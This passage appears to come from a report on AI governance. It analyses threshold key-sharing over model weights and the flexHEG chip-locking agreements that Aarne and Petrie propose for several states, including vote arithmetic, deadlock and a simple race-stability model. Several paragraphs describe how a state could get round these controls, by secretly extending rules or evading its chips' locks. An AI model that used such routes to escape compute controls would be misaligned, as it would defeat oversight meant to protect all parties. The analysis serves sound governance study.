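| Provider, customer, foreign partner, civil body | Regulator | Opens | Opens |
| Provider, regulator | Customer, foreign partner, civil body | Blocked | Blocked |

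With a threshold of three, the hospital network, the Canadian institute and the charity could start the model even if the company that made it and the US regulator both objected. The regulator would probably reject this arrangement for a dangerous model. With a threshold of four, the regulator and the company could stop the model together, so the US government could shut down a Canadian hospital's model by giving orders to both.

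No choice of threshold removes this conflict. With n parties and a threshold of t, it takes t parties to open the model and n − t + 1 to block it, and

t + (n − t + 1) = n + 1

With five parties, the number needed to open the model and the number needed to block it always add up to six, so making it harder to open the model in secret also makes it easier to shut down. Adding parties can raise both numbers. With nine parties and a threshold of five, it takes five to open the model and five to block it, but somebody has to find nine competent, independent parties.

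The holders' independence matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the US government controls the shares of the provider and the regulator, and the Canadian government controls those of the hospital network and the institute. With a threshold of four, the model opens only if both governments agree, and the charity's share makes no difference. With a threshold of three, either government can open the model with the charity's help. The charity then decides whenever the governments disagree, so it is an obvious target for bribes and threats.

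If four shares are needed to open the model and the charity loses its share, each remaining party can block access alone. If a second party loses its share, nobody can open the model again without a backup.

The parties can set different thresholds for different decisions. Any three could start an approved version of the software, which protects patients from a sudden shutdown, but four would have to approve new software that can read the weights or the prompts. This seems better than using either threshold for both decisions, because exporting the weights, unlike a restart, is irreversible.

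The arrangement depends on the provider having destroyed its own readable copy of the model. If it has kept one, it can run the model for itself and its allies regardless of how the others vote. Shared control over customers' copies would then protect customers from each other and from the state, but would not limit the provider's exclusive access.

### Rules that several states must sign

Aarne and Petrie apply similar ideas to agreements between countries. They would use flexHEG, the hardware described earlier that locks a chip unless its owner keeps installing signed updates. In the basic version, every member of a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must sign any new set of rules, but a majority can extend existing rules that are about to expire.

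Because every approver must sign each new rule, the others can't pass one that targets a single approver, such as a rule that slows down a type of chip only that approver uses. But they may be slow to respond to a new danger, and the rules can be only as strict as the approver most willing to take risks will accept.

The states could instead adopt rules with k of n votes. Aarne and Petrie say that a state needs n − k votes to block a rule, but the correct number is n − k + 1, as with the shares of a key. They expect each major state to insist on enough votes to block new rules by itself, which would bring the system back close to unanimity.

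The expiry date creates a risk of deadlock. If the approvers can't agree on new rules and nobody extends the old ones, every chip locks. A state that had secretly found a way round the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign anything, which would disable everyone else's chips while its own kept running. That state would then hold power the system was meant to share.

If a majority can extend the rules, one state cannot withhold approval to make demands of the others. With three approvers, however, two can refuse together and make demands of the third. Their own chips would lock as well, so the threat is credible only if they depend less on AI than the third does or can get around the lock.

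If one signature is enough for an extension, no party can coerce the others by withholding its signature, but cheating becomes easier. A state could publicly sign stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Chips could report which rules they are running, but the state might claim to have lost the chips in question. Aarne and Petrie also suggest devices that number every signature and cannot sign conflicting versions, though they leave the details to further research.

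Permanent permission for some uses is the most promising answer to deadlock. If the approvers had irrevocably allowed inference on models they had found safe, the Canadian hospital could keep using its model during any dispute, and a veto would mainly affect chips used to develop new AI. Aarne and Petrie think some people might welcome such a veto, because advanced AI development could affect all of humanity. But they expect permanent basic rules to be very hard to build into early devices. A companion report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), adds that early versions may have to compromise on security and how sophisticated the rules are.

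States also have to prefer the agreement to an AI race. Aarne and Petrie set the value of cooperating at 1 and the value of both catastrophe and defeat at 0. If W is the value of winning the race, p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe, states keep to the agreement when

W × (1 − p) × q < 1

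With W at 1.5 and p at 10 per cent, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if q is above 74 per cent. If W is 2, that threshold falls to 56 per cent. Aarne and Petrie admit that a state would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a catastrophe. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold at W = 1.5 falls from 74 to about 68 per cent. The agreement could therefore be stable, but whether it is depends on values that no government can measure.

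They think an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules. If one state cheats on a verification agreement, the others can stop complying at once, whereas under chip enforcement the honest states remain bound until they find a way out.

Even an agreement that never breaks down may be unfair to countries outside it. Requiring unanimous approval protects the approving states from one another, but three powerful states could all agree to keep the strongest models for themselves. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could join as a bloc with its own signature, which would give them a veto over new rules. The powerful states may not want to grant this, but the smaller ones have some bargaining power because no state can yet make the most advanced chips entirely on its own.
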